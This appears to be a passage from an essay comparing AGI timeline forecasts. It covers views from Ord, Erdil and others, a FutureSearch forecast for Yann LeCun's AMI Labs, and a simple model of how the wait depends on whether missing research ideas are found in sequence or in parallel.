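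Ord also expects a delay after the learning problem is solved. He compares a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but isn't ready to run Apple. He estimates that reaching senior-level skill could take anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies could pool their experience, and simulations might help, but even many copies can't experience events that haven't happened yet. The delay affects a self-learning architecture more than an LLM, because such an architecture is supposed to acquire its skills mainly by learning on the job. Forecasts need to include this delay if they are about performance at work rather than the ability to learn.

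Ege Erdil argues for a wait of decades on different grounds. In April 2025 he gave a median estimate of about 2045 for AI that could do any remote job. He had just co-founded a company that aims to automate work, so predicting a late date was not in his interest. He argued that AI had gained a few large abilities over the previous decade, such as playing games, using language and reasoning, while compute grew enormously. He thinks several more such abilities are missing, and that limits on power and money will slow the growth in compute before AI gains them all. His argument is strong if each new ability needs far more compute than the last, but it has little force against Byrnes, who thinks the right algorithm needs a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4.

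*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, argues mainly from the weaknesses of LLMs, which need huge amounts of data and generalise poorly to unfamiliar problems. Sutskever describes much the same weaknesses but still allows for a human-like learner by 2030, because he expects it to use another method. A forecaster who rules out AGI by 2032 must therefore also argue that nobody will find a new architecture and scale it up in time. The failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky are probably better evidence for that than the weaknesses of LLMs.

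### A forecast for AMI Labs

A forecast about one company is easier to check. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* (2026) appeared in August:

| Question | Forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First public product, model or API (a way for other software to use the model) | May 2028 | March 2027 to January 2031 |
| World model beats leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028 | 15% | – |
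| Valuation at the end of 2027 | $4.5 billion | $4.4 billion to $18.5 billion |

The 15% is low partly because AMI Labs must release a system, compare it with the best LLMs and win, and the result must be widely recognized or independently confirmed. The company's chief executive calls world models complementary to LLMs, so it may never seek that comparison. FutureSearch thinks a win would most likely come in predicting physical events or planning from video. The valuation stays flat because there is about an even chance that the company won't raise more money by then.

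The forecast's author admits to believing in LLMs, and that belief may have lowered these numbers. The predicted release date already looks doubtful, because AMI Labs published H-JEPA with its code in October. If that counts as a public model, it arrived five months before the forecast interval begins. FutureSearch based its estimate partly on the fact that the company had so far published only theory.

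A loss to LLMs in 2027 would be consistent with LeCun's forecast that AI near human level is five to ten years away. It would fit less well with his earlier prediction that a new architecture would displace LLMs by 2030, unless that architecture came from elsewhere.

### How many ideas are missing, and in what order?

Carmack thinks a handful of ideas are missing. How long they would take to find depends heavily on whether researchers have to find them one after another.

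Suppose there are three, and each takes five years on average. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of a discovery in any given month stays the same however long people have been looking. If nobody can start on the second idea before finding the first, or on the third before finding the second, the average total is

5 + 5 + 5 = 15 years.

If people can look for all three at once, there are three chances of a discovery every month, so the first takes 5/3 years on average. The next takes another 5/2 years, and the last takes another 5:

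5/3 + 5/2 + 5 ≈ 9 years.

The same method gives these figures for other numbers of ideas:

| Missing ideas | Average wait, in sequence | Chance within 10 years | Average wait, in parallel | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 86% | 5 years | 86% |
| 3 | 15 years | 32% | 9 years | 65% |
| 6 | 30 years | 2% | 12 years | 42% |

The five-year figure is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. Going from three ideas to six doubles the wait if the ideas must be found one after another, but adds only about a third if researchers can work on them all at once. Two forecasters who agree about how hard each idea is can therefore give dates decades apart.

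Sutton's OaK seems to lie between the two cases. It first needs reliable continual learning, then a way to construct useful features and a way to decide what to plan. If researchers can work on the last two at the same time, the average is 5 years for the first step plus 7.5 for the other two, or 12.5 years in total. If Sutton is right that most of the rest would follow from continual learning, the total could be nearer five years.

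Competition between programmes shortens the wait, since only one has to succeed. If two independent programmes each needed three ideas in sequence, the first to finish would take about 10 years on average, compared with 15 for a single programme. But real programmes aren't independent, because they can share unsolved problems. OaK and JEPA both lack a good way to decide what to think about, so if that problem is hard, it will delay both.

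The count may also be too low. LeCun warned of unforeseen obstacles, and some gaps will show up only after researchers have closed the earlier ones. Nobody can start work on those gaps early, so in this example each one adds the full five years.
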